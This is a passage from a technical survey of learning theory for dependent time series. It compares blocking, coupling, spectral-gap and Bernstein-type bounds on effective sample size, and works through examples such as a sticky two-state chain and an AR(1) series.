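At fixed confidence, B is therefore of order n^(r/(1+r)), so the fraction of the series that B represents shrinks toward zero as n grows. For r = 1, n = 1,000,000 and η = 0.01, the spacing is 10,000 and only 100 points remain.

| β(k) | Spacing | Points retained from 1,000,000 |
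|---|---|---|
| 0.8ᵏ | 64 | 15,625 |
| k⁻³ | 100 | 10,000 |
| k⁻² | 465 | 2,150 |
| k⁻¹ | 10,000 | 100 |
| k^(−1/2) | 215,444 | 4 |

The count also depends on the confidence level. At r = 1, reducing η from 0.01 to 0.0001 cuts the count from 100 points to 10. For β(k) = 0.8ᵏ, the same change lengthens the spacing from 64 to 84 and still leaves about 11,900 points.

Block counts in the literature appear to conflict because they correspond to different failure probabilities. Under ordinary geometric mixing, Meir lets the number of blocks μ grow only like √n, far more slowly than n/ln n. He fixes the error ε and balances the two terms of his bound. The first term shrinks exponentially in μ, so β(a) must do the same, which requires a block length a proportional to μ. Since 2aμ = n, both grow like √n. The larger count n/ln n is enough when the failure probability is fixed or falls like a power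 of n.

Some hypothesis classes need more blocks than others. For kernel classifiers, which compare a new input with the training inputs through a similarity function, Mohri and Rostamizadeh obtain a complexity term of order √n/μ, which vanishes only if the number of blocks μ grows faster than √n. Under algebraic mixing, they therefore need r > 1 and choose μ = ½n^((2r+1)/(2r+4)).

For slowly mixing series, the full average can be more accurate than the number of blocks suggests. Yu proved that if β(k) decays slightly faster than k⁻ˢ, the largest gap over a class of finite VC dimension shrinks at the rate n^(−s/(1+s)). According to *Reading Group* (Katsouris, 2022), her proof uses μ = ½n^(s/(1+s)) blocks, with s below 1. The error is therefore of order 1/μ, whereas Hoeffding's inequality for μ observations gives 1/√μ. With s = ½ and a million observations, that is roughly 0.01 instead of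 0.1, ignoring constants. The error can be smaller because the average of a long block usually varies much less than a single loss, while Hoeffding's inequality uses only the fact that this average lies between 0 and 1.

### The series of 18,000 values

For the AR(1) series with coefficient 0.8, β(k) decays like 0.8ᵏ, so c₂ = −ln 0.8 ≈ 0.22. Gahtan and Bronstein set the gap to d = (ln n)/c₂, which is about 45 steps for n = 18,000. Dividing 18,000 by 46 gives B ≈ 390.

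That calculation treats each example as a single value. Gahtan and Bronstein's predictors take a window of the last 32 values as input, so examples less than 32 steps apart share data. Adding the window to the gap gives 32 + 45 = 77 skipped examples and B ≈ 230. Keeping whole blocks of 77 examples, so that the bound covers the full training error, would leave only about 116 blocks.

The variance formula gave 2,000 for the mean of this series, roughly five times the 390 and nine times the 230 obtained by blocking. Blocking gives a smaller number because the gaps must be long enough that the dependence remaining across all of them adds up to a negligible amount, and the required gap length grows with ln n. For coefficients near 1, the variance-based number is about ½ ln n times the block count, before accounting for any input window. Part of the difference is due to the stronger guarantee,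 but part comes from the method of proof, and other proofs avoid this reduction in effective sample size for some learning problems.

With B = 230 and δ = 0.05, the last term of Gahtan and Bronstein's bound is 0.27 on a loss scale from 0 to 1. With 18,000 independent examples, it would be 0.03. The bound also adds a complexity term, which they calculate for temporal convolutional networks, neural networks that apply the same short filters at each position in the input window. For D layers and filters of length p, this term is proportional to √(D ln(2p)/B) times limits on the size of the weights and inputs. The bounds were orders of magnitude above the gaps they measured in experiments.

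Another weakness of their choice of gap is that the failure probability falls very slowly as the series grows. The gap makes β(d + 1) about 1/n, and summing this over B retained points leaves a failure probability of order 1/ln n. For the series of 18,000 values without the input window, this probability is about 0.014 if β(k) = 0.8ᵏ, which is tolerable, but halving it would take a series of roughly 324 million values, the square of 18,000.

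Doubling the gap fixes this. With d = 2(ln n)/c₂, β(d + 1) is about 1/n², and the total failure probability from the coupling falls below 1/n. The longer gap cuts the number of retained points roughly in half, from 390 to about 200. With the input window included, only the 45-step part of the gap has to double, and the number of retained points falls from 230 to about 146. For a series of fixed length, a smaller increase may be enough. Adding eleven steps to the gap lowers the failure probability from 0.014 to below 0.001 and leaves about 315 points.

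### Effective sample size as a free parameter

*Concentration Inequalities for Suprema of Empirical Processes with Dependent Data* (Amorino, Brownlees and Ghosh, 2026) covers every observation in another way, by dividing the series into interleaved sub-series. With a spacing of 3, the first sub-series contains observations 1, 4, 7 and so on, the second 2, 5, 8, and the third 3, 6, 9. The full average is a weighted average of the sub-series averages, so a bound that holds for every sub-series also holds for the full series. If there are about n/m sub-series, each has about m observations, which the proof replaces with independent copies.

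Their theorem leaves m free, and they call it the effective sample size. In the version they use for squared loss, where the data have tails no heavier than a Gaussian's, the theorem holds for every m from 1 to n, every x ≥ 2 and every y > 0. The largest gap over the class is below

C [(1 + γ₂)√(x/m) + (1 + γ₁)x/m] + C′y

except with probability at most

5(n/m) e^(−x) + 8(n/m) β(⌊n/(m + 1)⌋)^(1/4) / y.

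C and C′ are constants, and γ₁ and γ₂ are Talagrand's functionals, which measure the complexity of the class by dividing it into finer and finer pieces. The factor n/m appears because the bound must hold for all the sub-series at once. In the first term of the probability, increasing x by only a logarithmic term in n/m offsets this factor.

The fourth root of β gives a weaker bound than β itself would. When losses are bounded, a failed coupling can cause only a limited error, so the proof needs to control only how often coupling fails. With unbounded data, a rare failure could cause an enormous error. Amorino and colleagues therefore control the average distance between the observations and their independent copies, and this distance shrinks more slowly than β.

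A larger m reduces the terms with m in the denominator but shortens the lag ⌊n/(m + 1)⌋, which increases β. For 18,000 values with β(k) = 0.8ᵏ, the lag is 236 at m = 75, and the mixing part of the failure probability is about 0.004/y. The lag falls to 89 at m = 200 and 8 at m = 2,000, and the mixing part rises to about 5/y and 46/y. Only the value at m = 75 is useful for a small y, so the theorem supports an effective sample size of around 75 here.

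In the February 2026 version of the paper, Amorino and colleagues write that the mixing term is small when the effective sample size is large. Their formula implies the reverse, as does their description of the choice of m as a trade-off, because there would be no trade-off if every term improved as m grew. The mistake is in the commentary and does not affect the theorem.

They then apply the theorem to the predictor with the lowest training error. If β(k) ≤ k⁻ʳ with r > 4, they choose

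m = n^((r−4)/(r+2))

and show that the excess risk is at most of order √(ln m / m), with probability at least 1 − 13/m. They call the quantity they bound conditional risk, but they evaluate it on a draw independent of the series, so it is population risk in the sense used here. The result covers many nonlinear regression models, including neural networks with one hidden layer.

Amorino and colleagues conclude that empirical risk minimization attains an accuracy comparable to the i.i.d. case. This holds for the rate in m, but m can be very small. At r = 10, a million observations give m = 1,000 and a failure probability of 0.013. For bounded losses, keeping single points would leave about 167,000 of them for the same increase in failure probability. At r = 5, m is n^(1/7), and the stated probability 1 − 13/m is positive only once the series has about 63 million observations. The theorem's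 advantage is that it allows unbounded data and holds for every series length, whereas several earlier results require geometric mixing and need n to exceed an unspecified threshold.

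## What effective sample size do other concentration inequalities give?

Blocking discards the observations in the gaps between blocks. Other proofs use every observation and account for dependence through a factor in the exponent. For an average of bounded values, they give Hoeffding's inequality with an effective sample size, n_eff, in place of n.

A chain with two states, 0 and 1, allows a direct comparison. At each step it stays in its current state with probability 0.95 and switches otherwise. This is the sticky coin at s = 0.9, because a fresh flip matches the old value half the time. With n = 10,000, independent flips would give a 95% radius of 0.014, so the average would lie within 0.014 of one half with at least 95% probability. Blocking can keep one value in 83, a total of 120, which gives a radius of 0.13.

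### Adding up the influence of each observation

The martingale method works for any function f of the whole path that changes by at most c when one observation changes. For the average, c = 1/n. The proof tracks the expected value of f given the observations so far. Each new observation changes this expectation by a random step with mean zero, and Azuma's inequality bounds the sum of these steps when their sizes are limited. No step exceeds c when the data are independent, but dependence can make a step larger because an observation also changes the probabilities of later observations.

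Kontorovich and Ramanan (2008), in *Concentration inequalities for dependent random variables via the martingale method*, collect these influences in a dependency matrix Δ. It has ones on the diagonal and zeros below it. For i < j, the entry η_ij compares two pasts that agree before time i and differ at time i. It is the largest total variation distance between the distributions of (X_j, …, Xₙ) that such pasts can produce. The norm ‖Δ‖ is the largest row sum, and no step exceeds c‖Δ‖. Their theorem states that

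P(|f − E f| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−t² / (2nc²‖Δ‖²)),

so dependence divides n by ‖Δ‖². For the two-state chain η_ij = 0.9^(j−i), the row sum approaches 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, and the divisor is 100.

That suggests an effective sample size of 100, but the constants in the theorem give only 25. Kontorovich and Ramanan acknowledge that their constants are not sharp, since the best exponent for independent data is four times as large. *Concentration inequalities for Markov chains by Marton couplings and spectral methods* (Paulin, 2012) recovers the factor of four. Its proof uses a matrix built from couplings, in which two paths that differ at time i are continued jointly. Entry (i, j) is the largest probability that the paths still differ at time j. For the two-state chain, the norm of this matrix is again 10, which gives n_eff = 100 and a radius of 0.14.

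Paul-Marie Samson proved an inequality in 2000 that uses the square roots of the entries η_ij and covers only convex functions. It measures changes in the path by Euclidean distance, which suits functions that change little when many values change slightly. In the form that Kontorovich and Ramanan restate, it gives an effective sample size of about 7 for the average here.

Squaring the norm is expensive when mixing is slow. Paulin reduces the cost by grouping the series into blocks without gaps and treating each block as one variable. Let τ(ε) be the number of steps after which any two starting states lead to distributions within ε of each other. Then

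n_eff = n / [τ(ε) · ((2 − ε)/(1 − ε))²],

for whichever ε gives the largest value. The two-state chain does best with blocks of six, which raise n_eff from 100 to 170. If the chain stays put with probability 0.995 instead, the ungrouped method gives 1 and the grouped one 16. The first number falls with the square of the mixing time, the second only in proportion to it.

The matrix also gives results for processes that are not Markov chains. Kontorovich (2007), in *Constructing processes with prescribed mixing coefficients*, notes that φ-mixing coefficients bound its entries, and the triangle inequality gives η_ij ≤ 2φ(j − i). So if the φ coefficients have a finite sum, n_eff is a fixed fraction of n, even under algebraic mixing. With φ(k) = k⁻², a million observations have an effective sample size of about 92,000, compared with 2,150 from keeping only separated points.

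However, φ is determined by the worst-case past, and for many ordinary processes, such as the Gaussian AR(1) series, it does not decay as the time gap grows. In that series, two starting values that are far enough apart lead to almost disjoint distributions any number of steps ahead. Every entry above the diagonal is therefore 1, and the bound is useless. Kontorovich and Ramanan proved their theorem for countable state spaces. *Convergence of the adapted empirical measure for mixing observations* (Mirmominov and Wiesel, 2025) extends it to uncountable ones but does not remove this difficulty.

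### The spectral gap of a Markov chain

Averages along a Markov chain allow a sharper bound. Let λ be the largest correlation between any function of the current state and any function of the next one. It is 0 for independent data and 0.9 for the two-state chain. The absolute spectral gap is 1 − λ. For a stationary chain and any function of the state with values between 0 and 1, Fan, Jiang and Sun (2018), in *Hoeffding's lemma for general Markov chains and its applications to statistical learning*, prove the Hoeffding bound with

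n_eff = n(1 − λ)/(1 + λ).

The 10,000 values of the two-state chain count as 526, and the radius is 0.059.

The variance formula also gives an effective sample size of 526. Matching the variance does not by itself justify an exponential bound, but here λ limits the dependence of every function of the state, not only the one being averaged.

Kachaiev (2026), in *A short operator proof of Hoeffding inequalities for Markov chains*, gives a shorter proof, which shows that the worst case is the lazy chain. This chain keeps its state with probability λ and otherwise draws a new one from the stationary distribution. The proof writes the expected exponential of the sum as a product of operators and bounds it by one factor per observation, computed for the lazy chain. A convexity argument then replaces the function's values with its two extremes, where Hoeffding's original lemma applies. The two-state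 chain is lazy, and its variance requires the factor (1 − λ)/(1 + λ), so no bound of this form that holds for every chain with λ = 0.9 can give an effective sample size above 526.

For the AR(1) series with coefficient 0.8, λ is also 0.8. Its 18,000 values have an effective sample size of 2,000 for the average of any bounded function of the current value, compared with about 390 from blocking, and no factor of ln n is lost.

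This gain does not carry over directly to forecasting from a window of past values. A chain whose states are windows has λ = 1, because the current window contains all but one of the next window's values. Paulin's pseudo spectral gap can be used for such chains. It is the gap over k steps divided by k, for the k that makes this ratio largest. For the AR(1) series, with 32 inputs and one value to predict, the pseudo spectral gap is about 0.0245. If the loss has the largest possible variance, the corresponding inequality gives an n_eff of about 110 for small deviations, close to the 116 whole blocks found earlier.

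Some chains have a larger effective sample size than the formula with λ gives. In the alternating series 0, 1, 0, 1, each value determines the next, so λ = 1 and the formula gives an effective sample size of zero. When the same function is averaged at every step, Fan and colleagues replace λ by the largest correlation between a function of the current state and *the same* function of the next, or by 0 if that is negative. The alternating series then keeps its full n, although it is not mixing. Paulin shows why the function has to stay the same. If its sign is reversed at every second step, the deviations from the mean add up instead of cancelling.

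The chain also need not start from its stationary distribution. If the two-state chain starts in a known state, the failure probability at most doubles, and the radius rises from 0.059 to 0.065. The values must be bounded, however. Fan and colleagues prove that no finite factor works for a lazy chain with normally distributed values, because the chain can get stuck at an extreme value. The theorem needs only an upper bound on λ, but obtaining one from data is a separate problem.

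### Why the answers differ

| Method, two-state chain, n = 10,000 | n_eff | 95% radius |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding, if the data were independent | 10,000 | 0.014 |
| Spectral gap | 526 | 0.059 |
| Coupling, blocks of six | 170 | 0.10 |
| Keeping one value in 83 | 120 | 0.13 |
| Coupling, single observations | 100 | 0.14 |
| Kontorovich and Ramanan's constants | 25 | 0.27 |

The spectral bound covers only sums in which each term depends on one state, while the coupling bounds cover any function of the path with limited sensitivity to single observations. Learning theory needs such functions, including the largest generalization gap over a predictor class. If losses lie between 0 and 1, changing one example changes this gap by at most 1/n. A coupling bound shows that the gap stays near its expectation, but the expectation must be bounded separately. For a finite class, one can instead apply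 the spectral bound to each predictor and add up the failure probabilities.

Paulin finds that sums and more general functions need different methods to get sharp results. But generality does not explain the whole difference between 100 and 526. At each step, the two-state chain stays where it is with probability 0.95 or switches with probability 0.05. The expected values of f after these two outcomes differ by at most 10c, so the variance of the step is at most 0.95 × 0.05 × 100c² = 4.75c². An independent fair flip can contribute 0.25c², a nineteenth as much, and dividing 10,000 by 19 gives 526. Measured by variance, then, dependence reduces the effective sample size no more for a general function than for an average. The coupling proof gives 100 because it uses only the range of each step, as if stays and switches were equally likely.

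### Using the variance as well as the range

Bernstein's inequality uses both the variance and the range of the data. Merlevède, Peligrad and Rio (2009), in *Bernstein inequality and moderate deviations under strong mixing conditions*, extend it to α-mixing series that need not be Markov chains. If the values have mean zero, lie between −M and M, and have geometrically decaying α coefficients, then

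P(|X̄| ≥ ε) ≤ exp(−Cnε² / [v² + M²/n + εM(ln n)²]).

For a stationary series, v² is the variance plus twice the sum of the absolute autocovariances. When these are all nonnegative, it equals the long-run variance. The v² term dominates for small ε, so n_eff is then proportional to n/v². Dependence also enters through the last term, which matters only for larger deviations. In the two-state chain, v² = 4.75, and the two terms are equal at ε ≈ 0.11. The constant C depends on the mixing rate and has no stated value, so the theorem gives the right form but no number for the example.

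Paulin's Bernstein inequality for reversible chains, which behave the same forwards and backwards in time, has explicit constants. It gives the two-state chain a radius of 0.070, slightly worse than the spectral bound's 0.059. It does better when the variance is small. Suppose a lazy chain with λ = 0.9 has a loss of 1 in 1% of cases and 0 otherwise. The Bernstein radius is 0.040, while the Hoeffding radius is still 0.059. With 100,000 observations, the Bernstein radius falls to 0.006 and the Hoeffding radius to 0.019.

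The same idea makes blocking much less wasteful. Ziemann, Tu and colleagues (2024), in *Sharp Rates in Dependent Learning Theory*, open with a calculation for n mean-zero variables between −b and b, cut into independent blocks of length k. A block's sum can be as large as bk. Let s² be the variance of this sum divided by k. Applying Bernstein's inequality to the n/k sums shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the average is at most

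2√(s² ln(1/δ)/n) + 4bk ln(1/δ)/(3n).

The block length k multiplies only the second term, which shrinks like 1/n instead of 1/√n. If the variables within each block are independent, s² is the variance of one observation, and the first term is the same as without blocks. Hoeffding's inequality uses only the range of the sums and gives b√(2k ln(1/δ)/n), which is the bound for n/k observations even when all n are independent.

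For a million independent fair flips at δ = 0.05, using blocks of 100 raises the Bernstein bound from 0.0017 to 0.0019 and the Hoeffding bound from 0.0012 to 0.012. Bernstein's advantage is confined to small and moderate deviations, because the second term in its bound dominates when δ is extremely small.

The factor k can return when a bound must hold for a whole class of predictors. Proofs of fast rates compare the best predictor with others close to it. The differences in their losses have a small variance, but their range may not be similarly small. The second term can then become as large as the first, and Ziemann and colleagues need extra conditions on the class to prevent this.

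### One error bound with several sample sizes

A single analysis can involve several of these numbers. Zaytsev and colleagues study kernel mean matching, which estimates a predictor's risk in a new setting by reweighting old examples so that their inputs resemble the new ones. An appendix table lists the effective sample sizes they use. Their error bound also contains the nominal n:

| Source of error | Number used | What determines it |
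|---|---|---|
| Label noise, independent given the inputs | n | no loss |
| Average over dependent inputs, small deviations | n_eff | long-run variance |
| The same average, deviation of size t | n_eff(t) | long-run variance plus a term in t(ln n)² |
| Matching the old and new inputs | n/(ln n + ln(6/δ)) | block length |
| Practical confidence interval | n_eff from a Gaussian process | fitted correlations and smoothness |

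These numbers are not directly comparable, because they leave out the part of the dependence that is in the constants. With n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the matching formula gives an effective sample size of 714 for every geometrically mixing series, however fast it mixes. The mixing rate appears only in a constant that multiplies the error term.

The guarantee is also very loose. In simulations with responses between 0 and 1, the strict bound had a radius above 5. For the predictor's risk, the 95% interval based on the Gaussian process had a radius of 0.012 and contained the true value in 97% of trials, while the 95% interval based on the nominal n contained it in 85%. The Gaussian-process interval is an approximation without a finite-sample guarantee. On data from weather stations, its coverage for risk was only 71%, compared with 50% for the interval based on the nominal n. Differences between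 the stations, as well as dependence, may have contributed to that shortfall.

### A bound that adds the mixing time

In *Generalization for slowly mixing processes*, Maurer (2023) avoids dividing n by the mixing time. For losses f that change by at most L per unit of distance d between data points, and lie between 0 and 1, the bound states that with probability at least 1 − δ every f satisfies

E f(X) ≤ max f(Xᵢ) + (2L/(n − τ)) Σₖ min d(Xₖ, Xᵢ) + φ(τ) + D e ln(1/δ)/(n − τ).

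Here D is the diameter of the data space. The maximum is over the first n − τ observations, and the sum is over k from τ + 1 to n. For each Xₖ, the minimum is the distance to the nearest observation at least τ steps earlier. If new points usually fall close to old ones, a predictor that did well on the old points will also do well on the new ones.

The gap τ enters the bound through n − τ, φ(τ) and the choice of earlier observations in the distance term, but it never multiplies a term. Reducing the bound's last term to 0.01 with D = 1 and δ = 0.05 requires 814 + τ observations. With τ = 1,000 that is 1,814, whereas multiplying by the mixing time would give 814,000.

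The bound holds only for stationary, φ-mixing processes. It contains the largest training loss instead of the average, so it is useful only when the predictor fits almost every example, although an extension allows for a small fraction of outliers. The data must also be essentially low-dimensional, or new points will remain far from old ones. A user can check this last condition by computing Maurer's distance term from the sample.

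Slow mixing can still affect the distance term, because a slow process takes longer to visit all parts of the data space. Suppose there are 100 equally likely points, each at distance 1 from the others, with L = 1 and n = 10,000. Independent draws give a distance term of about 0.02. For a lazy chain that keeps its state with probability 0.9, φ(τ) first falls below 0.01 at a gap of about 44 steps. With that gap, the distance term is about 0.2.

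## When does dependence reduce what can be learned, and when does it not?

Most of the bounds so far get worse as a process mixes more slowly, but for some problems slower mixing makes learning more accurate. Simchowitz, Mania and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Without Mixing*, studied the series

Xₜ₊₁ = aXₜ + Wₜ, with X₀ = 0,

where the shocks Wₜ are independent normal variables and least squares estimates a from n steps. For positive a, a fixed confidence level and ignoring constants, the error |â − a| has three rates.

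| Value of a | Error of the estimate |
|---|---|
| Stable: below 1 by more than about 1/n | √((1 − a)/n) |
| Near the unit root: within about 1/n of 1 | 1/n |
| Explosive: above 1 by more than 1/n | a⁻ⁿ, times a constant that depends on a |

As a approaches 1, the series mixes more slowly, but the standard error of â keeps shrinking. At a = 1, the series is a random walk, which does not mix at all. With n = 18,000, increasing a from 0.8 to 0.99 reduces the standard error of â from about 0.0045 to 0.0011, while the effective sample size for the mean falls from 2,000 to about 90.

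When a is close to 1, it is easier to estimate because the values of Xₜ are larger in magnitude while the noise in each step stays the same. The estimation error is ΣXₜWₜ / ΣXₜ². Its numerator is typically about as large as √ΣXₜ² times the standard deviation of the shocks, so the error is of order 1/√ΣXₜ², measured in units of that standard deviation. A value of a close to 1 increases ΣXₜ² because each shock keeps moving the series for about 1/(1 − a) steps. In a random walk, Xₜ² grows on average in proportion to t, so ΣXₜ² grows like n² and the error shrinks like 1/n.

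A mixing-time argument counts the long memory of the series as a loss and misses the larger signal that comes with it.

Simchowitz and colleagues also treat vector series Xₜ₊₁ = AXₜ + Wₜ with d coordinates, where no eigenvalue of the matrix A is larger than 1 in absolute value. With probability at least 1 − δ, the least-squares error in A is at most of order

√( [d ln(d/δ) + ln det(ΓₙΓₖ⁻¹)] / [n λ(Γₖ)] ), where Γₖ = Σ Aˢ(Aˢ)ᵀ, summed over s from 0 to k − 1.

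Γₖ describes how far k shocks spread the state, and its smallest eigenvalue λ(Γₖ) gives the spread in the direction where they move it least. The proof cuts the series into blocks of length k only to show that the state moves enough in every direction. The number of blocks, n/k, must exceed a multiple of the term in square brackets. Once it does, a longer block can only increase λ(Γₖ), and the error bound still uses the full n rather than n/k. Up to logarithmic factors, no other estimator can do better.

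Mohamad Kazem Shirani Faradonbeh and colleagues had earlier bounded the numerator and denominator of the error separately. Their guarantee weakened near the unit root because the denominator varies widely there. Simchowitz and colleagues bound the two together, so a large denominator can offset a large numerator.

### Confining dependence to a burn-in

Ziemann and Tu (2022), in *Learning with little mixing*, extend the idea to nonlinear regression. Their model is

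Yₜ = f*(Xₜ) + Wₜ,

where Wₜ is martingale difference noise and the class F contains f*, so the problem is realizable. Setting Yₜ = Xₜ₊₁ turns it into forecasting. Least squares picks the function f̂ in F with the smallest squared error on the n observations. Its excess risk ‖f̂ − f*‖² is the expected squared difference between the two functions on a fresh path of the process.

The proof starts from the fact that f̂ fits the data at least as well as f* does. Writing g = f̂ − f*, this means Σ(Wₜ − g(Xₜ))² ≤ ΣWₜ². Expanding the square gives Σg(Xₜ)² ≤ 2ΣWₜg(Xₜ). Doubling both sides and subtracting Σg(Xₜ)² then gives

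(1/n) Σg(Xₜ)² ≤ (1/n) Σ[4Wₜg(Xₜ) − g(Xₜ)²] ≤ M,

where M is the largest value that the middle expression takes over all differences g = f − f* with f in F. M measures how well a difference between predictors can imitate the noise, with a penalty for large differences. For a linear class with one coefficient, M equals 4(ΣWₜXₜ)²/(nΣXₜ²), and for a stable series its expectation is about 4σ²/n, where σ² is the noise variance. The mixing time does not appear, because the products WₜXₜ are uncorrelated however slowly Xₜ mixes.

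This limits the average of g² on the observed inputs, but excess risk concerns fresh inputs. To get from one to the other, Ziemann and Tu show that with high probability every difference g with ‖g‖ ≥ r satisfies

(1/n) Σg(Xₜ)² ≥ ‖g‖²/8.

The bound on excess risk fails only if a large difference between f̂ and f* looks small in the sample. It still holds if the sample exaggerates the difference. Underestimation is also easier to control than exaggeration. A few huge terms can push a sum of nonnegative terms far above its mean, but the sum can fall far below its mean only if much of what usually contributes to it is missing.

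It can still go missing if g is large only on rare inputs. Trajectory hypercontractivity limits this by requiring, for constants C and α between 1 and 2,

E[average of g(Xₜ)⁴] ≤ C (E[average of g(Xₜ)²])^α.

If g equals 1 on a set of inputs with total probability p and 0 elsewhere, the condition with α = 2 holds only if C is at least 1/p. When every state of a finite chain has probability at least p, this condition holds with C = 1/p for every class of functions. With α = 1, any class whose differences are at most B satisfies the condition with C = B², so the condition does not restrict bounded classes.

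The main theorem combines these steps:

E‖f̂ − f*‖² ≤ 8E[M] + r² + B²Nᵣ exp(−n r^(4−2α) / (8C‖Δ‖²)).

- The first term is the effect of the noise. For independent inputs it has the same order as the usual bound, though not the best constant.
- The second term covers differences smaller than r, which the proof does not try to detect. The radius r is free, and Ziemann and Tu choose it so that r² is smaller than the first term.
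- The third term bounds the loss when the sample misses a large difference. Nᵣ is the number of functions needed to approximate all differences of size r. ‖Δ‖ is the norm of a dependency matrix like those above, with square roots of total variation distances as its entries.

Dependence in the inputs affects only the third term of the bound. When α = 2, the exponent in this term does not depend on the radius r, so for a class with finitely many parameters the term falls exponentially in n/‖Δ‖², while the first term falls like 1/n. Once n is large enough to pass a burn-in, the third term is negligible and the bound has the same order as for n independent inputs. When α = 1, the exponent contains nr²/‖Δ‖², so keeping the third term small requires r² to be at least of order ‖Δ‖²/n. The leading part of the bound then depends on the deflated sample size n/‖Δ‖² again.

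The guaranteed burn-in can be far longer than the real one. Suppose the input is the sticky coin with s = 0.9, and F contains every function of it with values between 0 and 1. Then C = 2, ‖Δ‖² is about 380 and Nᵣ is about 13. The third term falls below 1/n after roughly 85,000 observations, compared with about 120 for independent flips. In fact, a few hundred steps are enough, because least squares works once the coin has visited both states several times.

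For classes with finitely many parameters and α = 2, the theorem needs ‖Δ‖² to grow more slowly than n. This allows mixing slower than geometric. Summing the square roots in a row of Δ shows that, for ‖Δ‖² to stay of order n^b, the worst-case distance from the stationary distribution has to fall like 1/t^(2−b), not like 1/t^(1−b) as Ziemann and Tu say. Since b must be below 1, the distance must shrink faster than 1/t. For richer classes, ‖Δ‖² has to grow even more slowly. If the logarithm of the number of functions needed for accuracy ε grows like (1/ε)^q with q below 2, the error rate is n^(−2/(2+q)) and ‖Δ‖² has to grow more slowly than n^(2/(2+q)).

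The theorem does not directly cover the Gaussian AR(1) series, because the entries of its dependency matrix never decay. Ziemann and Tu handle such series by cutting off very large shocks, which gives a bounded series that almost always coincides with the original.

Geoffrey Wolfer and Aryeh Kontorovich found a similar burn-in for estimating the transition probabilities of a finite Markov chain. For example, when s = 0.9, each value of the sticky coin repeats the previous one with probability 0.95, independently of earlier repeats and switches. So n transitions count as n independent observations for estimating the chance of a repeat, although n values count as only n/19 for estimating the mean.

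### When the errors repeat themselves

The expected size of M did not depend on the mixing time because the products Wₜg(Xₜ) were uncorrelated. If the class does not contain the true conditional mean, the errors of its best predictor are partly predictable, so the products can be correlated.

Bresler, Nagaraj and colleagues (2020), in *Least Squares Regression with Markovian Data*, prove that this can cost a full factor of the mixing time. They consider linear regression with d coefficients on a Markov chain with mixing time t_mix. The target w* is the linear predictor with the lowest population risk, and σ² is its mean squared error. In the misspecified case, for large enough n, every algorithm has an excess risk of at least a constant times

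t_mix σ²d/n

on some chain. If the errors are independent noise instead, the lower bound is σ²d/n, and an algorithm attains it up to logarithmic factors.

The sticky coin at s = 0.9, with values +1 and −1 instead of 1 and 0, shows the difference. Suppose a learner fits Y = wX, with no intercept, to 10,000 observations.

In one problem, Yₜ = wXₜ + Wₜ, where Wₜ is fresh noise with variance σ². Since Xₜ² is always 1, the error of the least-squares estimate of w is the average of the products XₜWₜ. This average has variance σ²/n, so the effective sample size is the full 10,000.

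In the other problem, Y is always 1. The best w without an intercept is the mean of X, which is 0, and the errors have σ² = 1. The least squares estimate, ΣXₜYₜ/ΣXₜ², is the average of the coin's values, so we are again estimating the mean of a sticky coin. The estimate's variance is about 19/n, so the 10,000 observations count as about 526 independent ones.

In that time, the coin makes about 500 visits to its two states, each lasting 20 steps on average. When the noise is fresh, each step of a visit gives a new measurement at the same input. When Y is always 1, every later step of a visit repeats the same pair (X, Y). The only thing left to learn is how the coin divides its time between the states, and the accuracy of that estimate depends more on the number of visits than on the number of steps.

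Bresler and colleagues base their proof on a larger version of this chain. It has 2d states, one at each end of every coordinate axis, and stays in each for about t_mix steps at a time. Y is again always 1, so the best weight on an axis depends on how much time the chain spends at each end of that axis. They then make the chain leave some states slightly faster, which changes the best weights. In n steps the chain leaves each state only about n/(2d·t_mix) times, too few to detect this change, so any algorithm will often give the same answer for two chains with different best weights.

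Adding an intercept to the regression removes the problem, because the constant predictor 1 then fits without error. The deflation therefore depends on both the predictor class and the chain, and a richer class can raise the effective sample size.

### One theorem for both cases

Ziemann and colleagues drop the realizability assumption and let f* be the best predictor in the class. The noise Wₜ = Yₜ − f*(Xₜ) may now be correlated over time. Their leading term contains the quantity

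V = sup over g of Var( (1/√n) Σ Wₜ g(Xₜ)/‖g‖ ),

where g ranges over small differences from f*. This is the long-run variance of the products of noise and regressor, taken in the worst direction, as in the score rule for a fitted parameter. For a bounded class with d parameters, after a burn-in and with probability at least 1 − 4δ,

‖f̂ − f*‖² ≤ cV(d + ln(1/δ))/n,

where c is a constant.

The theorem is consistent with the lower bound of Bresler and colleagues because V is large for their chains. The following figures are for the coin with values +1 and −1.

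| Errors, n = 10,000 | V/σ² | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh noise at every step | 1 | 10,000 |
| Noise with autocorrelations 0.9ᵏ, independent of the coin | 9.5 | 1,050 |
| Y always 1, no intercept | 19 | 526 |

In the middle row, the class contains the true mean of Y given the current input, so the problem is realizable in that sense. The effective sample size still falls by a factor of 9.5 because past errors help predict the next one. It stays at the full n only if the best predictor in the class is also the conditional mean of Y given the whole past.

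Misspecification can also increase the effective sample size. If the coin switches, rather than stays, with probability 0.95, fitting Y = 1 without an intercept gives V = 1/19, so 10,000 observations count as 190,000 independent ones.

Ziemann and colleagues call their rate "near mixing-free" because the mixing time does not appear in it directly, although V can still depend on the mixing time. No general bound can replace V with something smaller, because the central limit theorem shows that the normalized sum of the products has variance V in the limit, even for a single function g.

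This result requires conditions on both the class and the process. The class must be convex or realizable, which empirical risk minimization also requires for independent data. It must also be weakly sub-Gaussian. For bounded functions, this means that the largest value of a difference g is at most L‖g‖^η for some constant L and η between 0 and 1, so a difference that is small on average cannot be large anywhere. Finite classes, many smoothly parameterized classes and classes of smooth functions meet this condition. For functions of d inputs with s bounded derivatives, η is 2s/(2s + d), and the burn-in can be exponentially long in d unless s grows with d.

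The process must be stationary and β-mixing, so the theorem does not cover the random walk that Simchowitz and colleagues handle. Its proof uses blocks whose length k meets the same condition as the spacing in the blocking argument, with δ as the failure probability allowed for the coupling. The block length affects only the burn-in, but can make it long. In Ziemann and colleagues' result for realizable linear regression with bounded data, n must exceed a constant multiple of k²(d + ln(1/δ)). For the sticky coin with 10,000 values and δ = 0.05, k is at least 70, so k²(d + ln(1/δ)) is at least about 19,600 before multiplying by the unspecified constant. The theorem may therefore not apply at this series length, even though the variances in the table are already accurate.

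Some burn-in is unavoidable, whatever the noise. Bresler and colleagues show this with a chain that has one common and one rare state, each of which reveals a different coefficient. Suppose the chain leaves the rare state with probability 1% per step and the common one with probability 0.11%, so it spends a tenth of its time in the rare state. Over 1,000 steps it has a 30% chance of never visiting the rare state. With independent draws that chance would be below 10⁻⁴⁵. Without a visit, no algorithm can learn the second coefficient, even from noiseless data. In general, the error left over from not knowing w* at the start shrinks no faster than

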